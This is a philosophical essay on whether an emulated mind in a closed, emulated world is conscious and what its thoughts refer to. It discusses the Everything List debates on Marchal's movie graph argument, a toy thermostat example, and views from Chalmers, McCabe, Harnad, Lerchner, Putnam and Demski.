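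In the introduction to his thesis, *Computation, Physis and Cognition*, Marchal concedes that matter is "not *logically* eliminated". He thinks it has become useless for explaining experience, and that Occam's razor therefore justifies discarding it. But if idle circuits help to determine which program a server is running, the server still explains why the emulated woman is peeling an orange and not burning the toast. Someone who accepts that odd role for idle circuits has no reason to apply the razor to the machine.

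## Does emulating the surroundings as well keep the mind physical?

Marchal has the engineers film Alice while she is dreaming because a dreamer hardly interacts with her surroundings, which keeps the circuit simple. Brent Meeker thought this simplification was the argument's mistake. In March 2015, in a thread started by LizR on the Everything List, he said that one could keep both computationalism and physical supervenience by giving up the assumption that conscious thought is independent of an external world.

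His reason was that consciousness is always consciousness of something. Thoughts, he said, have meaning only by reference to a world and to what the thinker might do in it. The film of Alice's gates doesn't interact with our world, so he argued that it isn't conscious in our world. But he had thought in 2008, when Marchal described the film to the list, that a materialist who accepts computationalism should accept that the film was conscious. Its pattern, he thought then, took its meaning from Alice's earlier life with mushrooms and caterpillars.

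LizR's obvious answer to the new objection was to simulate the world too. Meeker said the conclusion was then "no longer a new radical result". Many people already believe that a simulated world could contain conscious beings. The material running such a being's brain might look inert to us, but the brain would be active within the simulated world.

Meeker also refused to apply supervenience to an isolated sequence of brain states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* defines supervenience as a relation between two sets of properties, here the mental and the physical. The definition leaves open how much of the physical world the physical set must cover. If it covers only Alice's gates, the film and the original run must produce the same experience. If it also covers whatever her gates interact with, the experiences can differ, and a materialist can say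 that the film isn't conscious. But then what happens inside Alice's head doesn't by itself determine whether she is conscious, which Quentin Anciaux found unacceptable.

### A second run on the same inputs

Anciaux argued that a program can know its world only through its interface. Suppose the emulated woman spends a morning with her hardware body while the engineers store every signal that reaches her. In the afternoon they restart her program from the same state and play the signals back. Anciaux insisted that the inputs are exactly the same. The program can't tell the two runs apart, so he concluded that either both are conscious or neither is.

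He was right to insist on exactness. In the afternoon her motor signals have no effect, so if she put the orange down early, the recording would still supply the feel of peel under her thumb. She never does, because a deterministic program with the same starting state and inputs must do the same things.

The argument shows that she would report the same experiences and remember the same morning, but it doesn't quite show that she would have those experiences, unless consciousness depends only on a program and its inputs. Meeker denied that it does. He accepted that the program could run without its surroundings, but thought it got its meaning from them and that they might include evolutionary history.

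Meeker's view has a problem if the engineers run two copies of her at once. A splitter sends both copies the same signals from the same cameras, but only one copy's motor signals reach the hands. If consciousness requires being able to act, only the copy connected to the hands is conscious. Moving the output cable to the other copy would switch which one is conscious, even though each would go through the same states either way. Anciaux's view seems better here, at least about whether there is an experience.

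Accepting all this doesn't commit anyone to accepting that the film projected onto broken gates is conscious as well, though he said it does. In the afternoon run, every part of her brain still computes its state from the states of other parts, and the recording supplies only the signals at the edge, whereas the film supplies the state of every gate.

The list also argued about how many experiences there would be. Anciaux thought that Standish's view, on which a rerun adds no new experience, gives up physical supervenience. An ordinary program run three times in a virtual machine (software that imitates a computer) has run three times, and he thought the same had to be true of a conscious program. Papaioannou disagreed. He argued that if two computers were running his mind and one stopped, he would notice nothing, so the two runs effectively produce one conscious moment. But he thought at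 least one computer had to keep running, because the moment would end if they all stopped.

Marchal agreed that a hundred computers would produce one experience, but said he would rather have 1% of the runs turn hellish than 99%. Meeker asked whether the chance of hell in the 1% case would be 1 in 100 or 1 in 2, since there would be only two streams of experience. If it is 1 in 100, what a person should expect depends on the number of machines, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that machines contribute nothing. Marchal would say that the proportions that count are those among computations in arithmetic.

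### One controller in three settings

The toy controller shows what changes when a recording or an emulation replaces the surroundings. It switches the heating on when the last temperature was 0 or 1, and off otherwise.

In a real room, the controller reads a thermometer and operates a heater, and the air gets warmer and cooler. With a recording, the same circuit reads the temperatures 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 from a tape, and its output wire isn't connected to anything. With an emulated room, a second circuit computes the temperature from the controller's output. The voltages on the two circuits depend on each other, but nothing gets warm. In all three settings, the controller's output is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1.

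If someone changes the temperature reading, the controller responds correctly in every setting. The difference appears when someone holds the heating off in state 2.

| State | Any setting, left alone | Heating held off: real or emulated room | Heating held off: recorded temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| 2 | (2,1) | (2,0) | (2,0) |
| 3 | (3,0) | (1,0) | (3,0) |
| 4 | (2,0) | (0,1) | (2,0) |
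| 5 | (1,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) |
| 6 | (0,1) | (2,1) | (0,1) |

The real and emulated rooms cool down, and the controller turns the heating back on. The recorded temperature instead rises to 3, as though the heater had been on. A brain fed recorded signals likewise responds to its surroundings but can't affect them.

If we count the tape as part of the system, the recorded version has no inputs either. So an emulation can be closed without containing anything worth calling a world. Godfrey-Smith (2023) describes the usual simulation scenario as a fine-grained model that feeds us sensations and responds to our decisions, with a lot of computing technology behind it. The tape supplies sensations but doesn't respond to decisions, so it falls outside Meeker's concession, which applies to surroundings that respond.

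Later in the thread he argued that a process needs the right counterfactuals to be a computation, which means providing for every possible event. That might require including the person's whole past light cone, which is everything that could have affected her so far through signals no faster than light. The movie graph argument would then be about simulating a world, and he thought it trivial that a brain in a simulated world experiences that world.

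This requires too much of the brain. The controller can respond correctly to each of four temperatures without a model of the weather. A model of the surroundings is needed only to answer questions about what the surroundings would have done, such as whether the orange would have rolled off the table if she had let go. Telmo Menezes made a similar point in 2008, arguing that if Alice's consciousness depended on the entire universe, perhaps through quantum entanglement, the engineers would have to film the universe, and the film couldn't fit inside it. Anciaux replied that then either the universe is a computation or computationalism is false.

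### The same states with different meanings

Meeker's answer to Anciaux was that the same sequence of computations could amount to two different conscious thoughts in two different contexts, just as the same differential equations can describe two physical systems. A weight on a spring and the charge in a simple electrical circuit obey

$$m\ddot{x} = -kx \qquad\text{and}\qquad L\ddot{q} = -\frac{q}{C}.$$

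Here $x$ is the weight's displacement and $q$ is the charge. The two dots stand for acceleration, or its electrical counterpart, and the other letters are constants. The two equations are the same except for their letters. Similarly, the toy controller could be operating a pump that keeps the water in a tank between levels 0 and 3.

In a more extreme version of this worry, the states have no meaning until someone interprets them. Allen (2010), in *Against Mechanism*, points out that any set of bits can represent anything, given the right "one-time pad", a second string of bits that marks which bits of the message to flip. The pad 101010 turns the controller's run, 110001, into 011011, and other pads can turn it into any other six bits. Allen concluded that the meaning comes entirely from the interpreter.

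Papaioannou had suggested in 2008 that one half of a system can have meaning relative to the other half, which offers an answer to this. An outsider who applies a pad to the controller's bits doesn't change their effect on the emulated temperature, which rises after a 1 and falls after a 0 unless it is already at its limit. The recorded version offers much less basis for this kind of meaning, because its controller's bits have no effects to interpret.

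However, an emulated room that stands in this relation to its controller is also an emulated tank. If the woman's brain states are ambiguous without their context, emulating the context still leaves an ambiguity, because we can reinterpret the brain and its context together. Meeker therefore conceded too quickly that an emulated world would give the film what it lacks. Anciaux held that the context is internal to the program, which receives only signals and gives them their meaning itself. If the pattern of dependence is enough for an experience, the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect the experience, though it may affect what her thoughts refer to. If experience needs a richer kind of meaning, a closed emulation may not supply it.

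### Ahab on the page

Meeker's example of an emulated world was *Moby-Dick*. He said that if someone simulated the novel on a computer, Ishmael and Ahab would be conscious and experience the hunt for the white whale. He added that, according to Platonists, they experience it on the printed page too.

Moby-Dick contains far too little information to specify Ahab's brain and surroundings. The novel has a little over a million characters, whereas recording which of his nerve cells were firing at one instant would take about 86 billion bits. Somebody would have to invent nearly everything about his brain and the sea. A complete printout of a simulation would be a better example for a Platonist, but it raises the question of what "active" means.

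A brain is active *relative to its world* if, by that world's rules, it responds to its surroundings and they respond to it. An emulation is *carried out by a host* if a physical process goes through the emulation's states because of how the parts of the process affect one another. The woman's closed emulation meets both conditions while the server is running. The controller with recorded temperatures has a host but isn't active relative to a world, because it can't change anything in one. The printout has no host, but a Platonist can say that Ahab is active in it, because the rules connect each state with the next.

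Meeker partly agreed. He thought a simulation written out on paper would look inert to us but dynamic from within, and that its states needed only an order. He suggested the order could come from the states themselves, because later ones contain information about earlier ones. Bruce Kellett doubted that even an order was necessary, since each state could contain its own records of a past.

You could test this by writing the six states of the toy room's run on cards and shuffling them. The room has no memory, so the cards alone don't show which comes first, but anyone with the room's table can put them back into a cycle. The woman's cards would contain her memories, so someone might need less help to put them in order. No card affects another in either case. If you change (2,1) to (2,0) on one card, the next card is still (3,0). The printout fails the same test as the recorded temperatures,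 for the brain as well as the surroundings.

Kellett could reply, much as Tegmark does, that in a four-dimensional universe where nothing changes, we are just conscious recordings ourselves. But if an earlier part of such a universe had been different, its laws would have made the later parts different too, whereas changing the first card in a recording leaves the other cards the same unless somebody works out new ones.

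Meeker's claim that the result isn't radical therefore holds for a *Moby-Dick* simulated on a working computer, but not for the printed version. If the printed page is enough for a mind, then a mind doesn't need any physical process, which is very close to the conclusion that Marchal wanted and Meeker was resisting.

### Whether the closed version needs the server

One response is that the closed emulation is as physical as any other program. The server draws current, and the stored state of the woman's thumb helps determine the next stored state of the peel. Both remain true after the engineers disconnect the cameras, so the emulation still needs the server even when nobody outside can observe it.

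This is correct as long as the server actually runs the program. An efficient system might skip a program because it is closed. *The simulation argument, as I understand it*, a LessWrong post, suggests storing an emulated person whom nobody contacts as a starting state and a counter. The counter records how many times to apply the update function if anyone ever contacts them. If all humans had become emulations, the whole world could just increase the counter and still produce the correct outputs.

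A counter, like a clock on the wall, has no separate parts for the heating and the temperature in the emulated world, so engineers who replaced the server's work with a counter would no longer be running the emulated woman's program. If her experience depends on something carrying out that program, it would stop.

The opposite response is that emulating the surroundings as well removes the last reason to require a physical computer. While she had a hardware body, her brain needed signals from a real orange, and something physical had to receive them. Once the orange is part of the program, the argument goes, everything she interacts with is inside the same mathematical description, and that description doesn't need a machine. Meeker wasn't arguing for this view, but one of his remarks points toward it. He said that if the whole world is simulated, calling it simulated is meaningless, since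 the word makes sense only in relation to a really real world.

He may be right about the word, since the woman's kitchen might not copy any kitchen that ever existed. But the server runs the program whether or not the program copies something real.

The wider argument relies on one reason for requiring a host, but there are others. A computationalist who required a host for the brain while it had a body presumably did so mainly because they thought that somebody's thinking has to take place somewhere, not because of the orange. A closed emulation does, however, remove most of the evidence an outsider could use to judge whether the mind is conscious. In the 2015 thread, Marchal said that we can see that a film isn't conscious by trying to talk to James Bond on the screen. The woman in her closed kitchen wouldn't answer either. He also said that a recording has no input or output, and that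 nobody would accept one from a doctor as a replacement brain, but a closed emulation of a brain and its world has no input or output either.

Marchal's explanation was that a computation is counterfactually correct and a film isn't. In 2008, though, he had rejected the film's lack of counterfactuals as a reason to deny that it is conscious, because Maudlin's idle machinery could supply them. These positions are consistent if the counterfactuals belong to the abstract computation and not to the machinery. A materialist who wants to use counterfactuals to distinguish the server from the film has to show that the physical server has them.

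### What could have been different

The counterfactuals were easy to state when the woman had a hardware body. If the cameras had sent a different signal, she would have acted differently. The closed emulation has no cameras, so counterfactuals about different input no longer apply to the system as a whole. Counterfactuals about a different starting state, or about someone intervening in the host, could replace them.

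The toy room shows that these aren't the same. Suppose the third state had been (1,0) instead of (3,0). The room could have reached (1,0) lawfully by starting from (3,0) and passing through (2,0). Or it could have started from (1,1), as it actually did, and moved to (2,1) before someone reset the wires to (1,0). These pasts are different, but the next state is (0,1) in both cases.

The room's two unvisited states, (3,1) and (0,0), are more restrictive because no state leads to them. The heating is on only if the temperature was 0 or 1 a step earlier, and the temperature can't rise from there to 3 in one step. The heating is off only if the temperature was 2 or 3 a step earlier, and it can't fall from there to 0 in one step. A closed room can be in one of these states only if it starts there or somebody puts it there. In a room with a real window, a cold draught could also put it there.

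For the woman, "if the phone had rung" could mean that her world began differently, so that somebody in it was about to call. It could also mean that an engineer wrote a ringing phone into the server's memory, in which case the ring would have no cause in her world. Following Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, philosophers usually analyse such claims by asking what happens in the nearest possible worlds where the phone rings. Arvan, in *A Refutation of the Lewis-Stalnaker Analysis of Counterfactuals*, argues that this analysis ought to extend to a simulated world, with possible simulations in place of possible worlds, and that the analysis is false. Lewis preferred to keep the past as it was and imagine a small miracle just before the event, which an engineer could perform in a closed emulation.

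*Causal Universes* describes a much larger intervention. A computer saves the state of a simulated universe every nanosecond. When somebody inside uses a time machine at 9 p.m., the computer loads the state from 8 p.m. and inserts the traveller. Within the simulation, the traveller arrives at 8, before the departure at 9 that caused the arrival. There is no loop in the computer's own time, because it simulates the hour from 8 to 9, then loads the old state and continues. The order of causes in a simulated world can therefore differ from the order in the computer running it, which is another reason to distinguish activity in the world from activity in the machine.

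LizR asked how a system could "know" that it was counterfactually correct if it never passed through any of the alternative states. Meeker suggested that quantum mechanics might make the alternatives real, or that consciousness might not be physical and so could be absent from a replay with the same physical states. LizR pointed out that the second suggestion seems to give up physical supervenience.

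*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) gives a better answer. It describes a grid like Conway's Life built from switches that lie in a random heap, joined by tangled wires, many of which carry unrelated signals. Watching the switches go on and off reveals little about which ones are neighbours in the grid. To find that out, you have to trace which switch affects which. Similarly, in the server's memory, the bytes that represent the orange needn't be near those that represent the thumb. They are part of one kitchen because a change in one set would lead to a change in the other. The system therefore needs no information about its counterfactuals for them to help determine which world it is running.

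Someone inside the emulation would still be unable to check some facts about the computer running it. Standish compares a program that combines two values with AND to one that uses OR. If the two values are always equal, both programs give the same results. In a closed emulation with a fixed start, the values might stay equal for as long as the program runs, and then nothing an emulated person did would reveal which instruction the computer was using. An engineer outside could find out by changing one of the values.

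That gives the materialist a physical difference to cite, but a Platonist can answer that the toy room's table includes its unused rows whether or not a machine runs it. While the woman still had her hardware body, mathematics alone couldn't settle all the counterfactuals, because some depended on what a real orange would have done. Once her surroundings are emulated too, the emulation's rules settle them all. If a mind needed only the right conditionals to be true, the emulated kitchen would meet that requirement without a server.

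A materialist has to say that conditionals aren't enough, and that an intervention must have something to act on. If an engineer overwrites the orange in the server's memory, the running program will produce a different next state. The mathematics contains a separate sequence in which the orange was different, but nobody can turn the original sequence into that one.

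## Is an emulated world a world, and what are the thoughts of its inhabitants about?

An engineer can make the woman's orange disappear by overwriting part of the running server's memory. This doesn't settle whether that part of the memory is an orange or only a record that people can read as one. Philosophers usually discuss this question using the example of simulated weather.

John Searle pointed out in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. He thought it just as unreasonable to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, who reprinted his article with a critical reply in their anthology *The Mind's I*, asked who was supposed to be getting wet. The simulated storm doesn't wet people standing next to the computer, but if the simulation includes a town, the storm soaks the townspeople's simulated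 clothes and they run indoors.

The isolation works in both directions. A commenter on LessWrong observed that if you turn your computer upside down during a city-building game, the inhabitants don't fall into the sky. So simulated rain could still be rain to someone inside the simulation, even though it leaves the engineers dry. However, Hofstadter and Dennett's question has an answer only if there is somebody inside. Searle denies that there is, and the storm example doesn't settle whether he is right.

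Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that the word "simulation" covers several different relations. A climate model simulates a storm because people interpret its variables as pressure and temperature. A machine that implements a computation also *intrinsically realises* it if the distinctions between the machine's states affect what it does, and aren't just groupings that an observer chose. A machine *duplicates* a storm only if it also reproduces the storm's physical make-up. If consciousness depends on organisation, a computer could have it without duplicating a brain. Kanai and Ma claim that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation has to say what relevant structure the simulation lacks, but they don't claim to have shown that consciousness depends on organisation.

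Their earlier theory defined a system's states by outward behaviour alone. Two states $x$ and $y$ counted as the same if

$$o(\delta^*(x,w)) = o(\delta^*(y,w)) \quad\text{for every input sequence } w,$$

where $\delta^*(x,w)$ is the state that the system reaches from $x$ after the inputs $w$, and $o$ is the output it then gives. The toy room has no inputs, so $w$ just counts the steps. Someone who can see only whether the heating is on can distinguish six of its eight states, because (2,1) and (3,1) both lead to on, off, off, off, on, on, and (1,0) and (0,0) also lead to identical sequences. Someone who can see nothing can't distinguish any of them. By this definition a closed emulation that reports nothing has a single state, just like a blank screen. Kanai and Ma now add what would happen to each internal part if somebody interfered with the others, and a closed emulation leaves them no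 alternative.

### A tornado made of numbers

McCabe (2018) argues in *Universe creation on a computer* that a digital computer can't contain a world and therefore can't contain anyone living in one. He is replying to Bostrom and to the physicist Frank Tipler, who suggested that our universe might be a program running in another universe.

McCabe uses the example of a tornado, which moves according to the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids. If a tornado is defined as a mass of moving air, there can't be one in a computer. It could instead be defined as anything that realises a certain solution of the equations. Even then, McCabe says, the computer must have physical properties for the equations' variables to refer to, as the air has pressure and velocity. The variables can't refer to the exact voltages, because these differ each time the program runs, or to the numbers in memory, because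 groups of bits represent numbers only under a convention.

McCabe supports this by classifying representations. A wind-tunnel model represents a racing car by sharing its shape, and the map of the London Underground represents the network by sharing its connections. A brain state represents a tree because light from the tree helped to cause it. A light switch represents the number 1 only if somebody decides that it does, and McCabe thinks computer memory represents a tornado in the same way. If the convention changed, the resemblance would disappear. He leaves open whether an analog computer, whose physical quantities could vary in the same pattern as the tornado's, might represent it better.

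The toy room shows why this is wrong. If you swap the labels 0 and 1 on its three wires, the wires still go through a cycle of six states, and the two remaining states still lead into the cycle at opposite points. A real room that followed the same rules would also have that structure, without anyone having to decide that it does. The variation in voltage is not a serious difficulty, since the Underground map ignores the length of every tunnel and still has the same connections as the network.

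A more modest version of the argument survives. The wires have the same structure as a water tank as well as a room, so the structure alone doesn't make them a room. And if an orange is by definition a fruit with juice in it, the server contains no oranges. A functionalist can accept both points, because functionalists don't define minds by what they contain. McCabe needs his stronger claim, that nothing objective relates a digital simulation to what it simulates, to show that the server contains no people either.

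When the woman had a hardware body, light from a real orange entered the cameras and caused the server's states. By McCabe's standard for brains, those states represented the orange objectively. His classification implies that they lost that connection when the engineers emulated the kitchen, though he doesn't discuss this.

### Symbols joined to symbols

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad regards that loss as decisive. In 1990 he asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who use it. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese could look up a word, then the words in its definition, and continue forever without finding out what any of them meant. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*. To solve it, he proposed using senses and movement to connect some of the symbols to the things they stand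 for.

He argues that an emulated environment doesn't provide that connection, because the programs for the brain and the kitchen both consist of ungrounded symbols, so joining them only produces a larger set of ungrounded symbols.

The comparison with a dictionary is unfair in one respect, because dictionary entries don't affect each other. In a running emulation, the state of the woman's thumb changes the state of the peel, which changes what she feels next. Harnad could answer that this is still only a pattern of influences, which might equally well describe something else, and he would be right, as the room and the tank show. So he has a good case that nothing in a closed emulation could give its inhabitants thoughts about fruit from a real market, but a weaker case that they couldn't think about whatever is on the other side of their interface.

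### Lerchner's mapmaker

Harnad's objection would lapse if the engineers reconnected the cameras. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that no connection would help. Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind, is writing about whether AI could be conscious, but his argument applies to emulated brains too:

1. Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously, whereas a computation needs a finite alphabet of symbols.
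2. A transistor can settle at a stable voltage by itself, but only an agent with concepts can make that voltage count as a 1. Lerchner calls the agent a *mapmaker*.
3. Concepts come from experience. A mapmaker acquires the concept of red by seeing red things and extracting what the experiences have in common.
4. So there has to be consciousness before there can be computation, and computation can't be what produces consciousness.

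Lerchner also distinguishes *simulation*, which manipulates symbols to track a process, from *instantiation*, which reproduces the physical process. A graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making a molecule of glucose. A mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones that a living heart does. He thinks an artificial system could be conscious without being alive, but that this would be due to its physical constitution rather than its program.

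His second premise is a version of Searle's claim that a system computes only relative to an observer, but he supports it with a new example. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that doesn't affect the computation, and Lerchner says this is because the mapmaker has decided to treat both voltages as the same symbol. In a working circuit, though, the next gate responds in almost the same way to both, and it would continue to do so if all the engineers died. The gate itself groups the voltages, and the engineers only supply the names 0 and 1, which a functionalist doesn't need. By Kanai and Ma's test, the distinction belongs to the machine.

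The third premise can also be disputed. The forum post *computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* cites Alex Bogdan's objection that Lerchner assumes having a concept requires consciousness, which risks settling the question by definition.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Nobody could have had the concept of digestion before there were conscious people, but stomachs were digesting food long before that. Functionalists think that the process we call computation produces experience whether or not anyone calls it computation.

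In a separate argument about causes, Lerchner points out that a logic gate in a server simulating a brain switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. He argues that if experiences have physical effects, they must be physical processes themselves, and that the supposed content of the computation has no effects at all. But a neuron also fires because charged particles cross its membrane. Lerchner can say that in a brain those physical events constitute the pain, but a functionalist can say the same about the server, and Lerchner's argument gives no independent reason to accept one answer and reject the other.

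The photosynthesis example is harder to assess. The forum post accepts it but replies that thinking is information processing, whether in a brain that lifts a coffee cup or a robot that closes a gripper. The robot example doesn't answer Lerchner, who agrees that voltages can move things. A better example is a program that simulates a pocket calculator. It gives 7,006,652 as the product of 1,234 and 5,678, which is the actual product, not a simulated one. Another LessWrong commenter suggested that people who argue about simulated minds are mostly trying to make experience seem more like multiplication or more like Jupiter's gravity. The storm and photosynthesis examples were bound to favour Searle and Lerchner, because we already knew that water and glucose were particular substances.

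*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which is sympathetic to Lerchner, proposes physical identity as the test of whether a system instantiates a process. But no two brains are physically identical, and Lerchner allows that something quite unlike a brain might qualify. Applying the test therefore requires deciding which physical features matter, and that takes at least part of the theory of consciousness that Lerchner hoped to do without.

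In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) is inclined to think that experience depends partly on large-scale electrical oscillations in the brain. He thinks that writing numbers very quickly to memory addresses that stand for positions would only represent those oscillations. Realising them would require a materially different version of the process, with the right relations between its parts. He calls this a bet about the brain and admits he might be wrong. It is still a better reason to doubt that the server could be conscious than any argument about mapmakers, because research on brains could support or undermine it.

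### Real digital oranges

In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a reply to critics of his book *Reality+*, Chalmers defends the opposite view. According to his *simulation realism*, if we are in a lifelong computer simulation, the objects around us are real. They are digital objects, made of bits roughly as other objects are made of molecules. Someone who has lived there since birth and believes that there is an orange on the table is usually right, even if she has a false theory about what oranges are ultimately made of, as everyone did before the discovery of atoms.

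The claim that an emulated world is a world requires a premise about physics called structuralism. According to structuralism, physical theories describe how things are related and affect one another, but not what they are like apart from that. A photon is then whatever plays the role physics gives to photons. If something digital plays that role, there are photons, and a physics textbook written inside the simulation could be true.

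Chalmers treats space in the same way. Things change their location continuously when they move, and they generally interact more when they are closer together. A thing at a certain distance tends to cause experiences of something at that distance. Whatever properties play these roles are spatial properties. If the woman's thumb can touch the peel of her orange only after the thumb's stored coordinates have passed through the values in between, those coordinates play the role of location. The distance between the thumb and the orange is therefore not the distance between their bytes in the server.

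According to Chalmers, Terence Horgan objects that we know more about space than the role it plays. We are directly acquainted in experience with spatial properties, such as an orange's being round and within reach. A brain in a vat that receives signals from a computer has the same experiences, so it attributes the same properties to the things around it. But those things don't have these properties, so most of the brain's beliefs about its surroundings are false.

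Chalmers agrees with part of this. He distinguishes the world as experience seems to present it, which he calls *Edenic* after the Garden of Eden, from the world that makes our ordinary beliefs true. In Eden, an apple would be covered with a primitive redness. Science has persuaded many people that no apple is like that, but it is still true that apples are red, because they have some physical property that plays the role of redness. Space in Eden would be Euclidean, the same for every observer, and fundamental. The space of modern physics is curved, depends on the observer's frame of reference, and may be made of something more basic, yet people still accept that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall. Chalmers says the inhabitants of a simulation would also lack Edenic space, but their measurements of length would still be true.

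Horgan accepts a similar account of colour but not of space. He also says that digital properties fail to meet certain conditions for being what our spatial words refer to, one of which is that we must perceive objects that have those properties. Chalmers answers that the inhabitants do perceive digital objects. This doesn't advance the argument much, because the dispute is about whether those are the right objects. His comparison with physics is more persuasive. If learning that space is curved and relative didn't make all our beliefs about distance false, we can't have learned as much about space through acquaintance as Horgan supposes. But Horgan could say that relativity revised our view of the distances between things, whereas the digital account replaces those distances with something that isn't distance.

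Christopher Peacocke argues the point with the example of a world that has two dimensions of space, in which sounds affect one another only if they are close in pitch. Pitch would have part of the role that Chalmers gives to space, and sounds could move up and down in it, but it would still be pitch rather than a dimension of space. Chalmers replies that if pitch also caused our experiences of depth, we would say we had discovered what the third dimension was made of. He finds the case less clear if pitch didn't cause any spatial experiences.

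That concession matters for the simulated storm, because if experience helps to determine what counts as space, it is doubtful that a storm with nobody in it takes place anywhere. Simulation realism works best for a world that already has conscious inhabitants, so it can't show that a simulation has any. Chalmers argues for conscious simulated brains on other grounds. Someone who doubts that the emulated woman is conscious can accept everything he says about oranges in inhabited simulations and still deny that the simulation on the server is inhabited.

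### Whether a digital orange needs a host

Chalmers's structuralism doesn't support the view that a mathematical object with the same structure as a digital orange is just as good an orange. His premise is that physical theories describe only structure, which is compatible with there being something that has the structure. His account of space also depends on causes, since digital properties qualify as spatial partly because they bring about spatial experiences. An unrun program includes a rule under which one state follows another, but unless Tegmark is right about mathematical existence, nothing in it brings anything about. So Chalmers's digital objects need a host, or at least something that does what a host does.

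Schwitzgebel describes this dependence as one-sided. If the computer loses power, the simulated world ends, but events in the simulated world need not affect the world containing the computer. He adds that the host needn't be material. Hilary Putnam remarked that a computer could be made of soul-stuff, and Schwitzgebel develops the idea with an immaterial soul that has a perfect memory, exists in time and has causal powers but no location. If such a soul ran the woman's program, her orange would depend on the soul as it now depends on the server. In this example she doesn't need matter but still needs a host, so it doesn't support the view that she needs neither.

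Schwitzgebel also raises a difficulty for identifying the orange with a particular digital object. A computer game may generate a treasure chest only when a player opens the door in front of it. Until then, no single object in the computer corresponds to the chest, but it still seems right to say that the chest is there, because a player who opened the door would see it. Suppose the woman's server handles her fruit drawer this way. While the drawer is closed, her belief that it holds four oranges is true in the sense that she would find four if she opened it, but the server contains no four objects that are the oranges. Many of the inhabitants' ordinary beliefs might then be true because of what the host would do, not because of any digital objects it currently stores.

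### Brains in vats

Putnam's best-known contribution to this subject is an argument about reference in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagines that all sentient creatures are brains in a vat and always have been. Automatic machinery, which exists by pure chance, feeds them the experiences of an ordinary world. When one of these brains thinks "there is a tree", its word "tree" has never had any connection with a tree. Putnam compares the brain to an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because resemblance isn't enough for one thing to stand for another.

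Putnam suggests that when a brain in a vat uses the word "tree", it refers to trees in the image, to the electrical impulses that cause its tree experiences, or to the features of the program that cause those impulses. The word "vat" works the same way, so when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it isn't thinking about the vat that contains it, and its thought is false. Putnam concludes that nobody in that situation could truly think that they were in it. He has shown only that such brains would need a different language to describe themselves, which doesn't rule out their existence.

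This fits well with Chalmers's view for someone who has always lived in a simulation. Her word "orange" refers to the digital things she has been calling oranges. The emulated woman is different, because she learned the word from real fruit. McCabe imagines a similar newcomer, although he uses the case to discuss scepticism rather than reference. A man lives in the real world for thirty years. One night a scientist drugs him, removes his brain and connects it to a computer that simulates everything he knew. He wakes up and thinks he is in his own bedroom. He is wrong, because his words "my bedroom" refer to the real room across town.

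Philosophers call what happens to newcomers like these *slow switching*. If somebody secretly moves you to a planet where a different liquid looks and behaves like water, your word "water" at first refers to what you used to drink. Many philosophers think that after you have talked about the new liquid for enough years, the word refers to the new liquid instead. Nobody has convincingly explained when the change happens or what the word refers to in the meantime.

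### The temperature of the room

The AI researcher Abram Demski describes a case that he credits to Sahil, with whom he has long discussed these questions. You are lying in bed, moving the blankets, opening a window and adjusting the air conditioning to get comfortable. Without your noticing, an alien intelligence scans you and your surroundings down to the molecules and starts a practically perfect simulation. If the alien computer overheats, it will fail and your copy will stop. But your copy knows nothing about the computer and keeps adjusting the blankets. Its thoughts about temperature are about the simulated temperature, but its existence depends on the temperature of the alien computer.

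Sahil concludes that a person who can run on any hardware has lost the ties to their hardware that they would need to look after themselves. He thinks people who treat minds as computations overlook these ties, and he predicts that a person copied this way would have difficulty engaging with the world outside the emulation, even with some help. Demski agrees that copying someone without their knowledge damages their ability to refer to what matters to them, but he thinks this is easy to repair by telling the copy what happened. The copy will then have two ideas of temperature instead of one. The simulated temperature will matter when it chooses a blanket, and the processor's temperature when someone asks where to put the computer.

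One commenter on Demski's discussion thought the problem was smaller. The commenter argued that if the simulation is good enough, a copy that gets too cold will shiver, fall ill and die within it. Simulated temperature therefore affects the copy in every way that real temperature affected the original, and the copy's wish to stay warm is as sensible as yours.

The commenter is right about the blankets but doesn't answer Sahil's point about the computer. A biological person in a cold room only has to keep one body alive. The copy has to survive in its world and also needs that world to keep running, and evolution has prepared it only for the first. The original person is in a similar position, though, since our lives depend on the sun and nobody could refer to nuclear fusion until quite recently.

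Sahil and the commenter both assume that the copy's thoughts about temperature are immediately about the simulated temperature, which isn't quite true if newcomers' words keep their old reference for a while. Suppose the emulated woman looks at her kitchen thermometer on the first morning and says that it is 18 degrees. She is regulating a number in the server, but her word "degrees" still refers to the heat of real rooms, and nothing in her kitchen has any heat. The feedback that controls her behaviour changes as soon as she enters the emulated world, but the reference of her words may take years to change.

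Demski's repair also works less well for her than for the copy in bed, because her emulation is closed and nobody can tell her anything once it has started. The engineers could put a letter on the kitchen table in the starting state, explaining where she is. Because the letter would come from people who had seen the server, she could use it to think about the server, which Putnam's brains could never do about their vat. She would then know that her life depended on the server, but she couldn't do anything to affect it, such as asking someone to turn up the cooling.

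### Moving into the emulation

The engineers made two changes together, but each could be made alone. They could connect the woman's own brain to an emulated kitchen, as in McCabe's kidnapping. They could instead replace her brain with a computation and leave her, with a hardware body, in the real kitchen. Or they could do both. The table gives the most natural verdict for each position, though not all of these writers discuss every case.

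| | Own brain, emulated kitchen | Computed brain, real kitchen | Both computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCabe | A person with an illusory world | Nobody | Nobody |
| Harnad | Her words keep the meaning they had | Her symbols can be grounded | Symbols without meaning |
| Lerchner | Conscious | Not conscious, though the symbols track real things | Not conscious |
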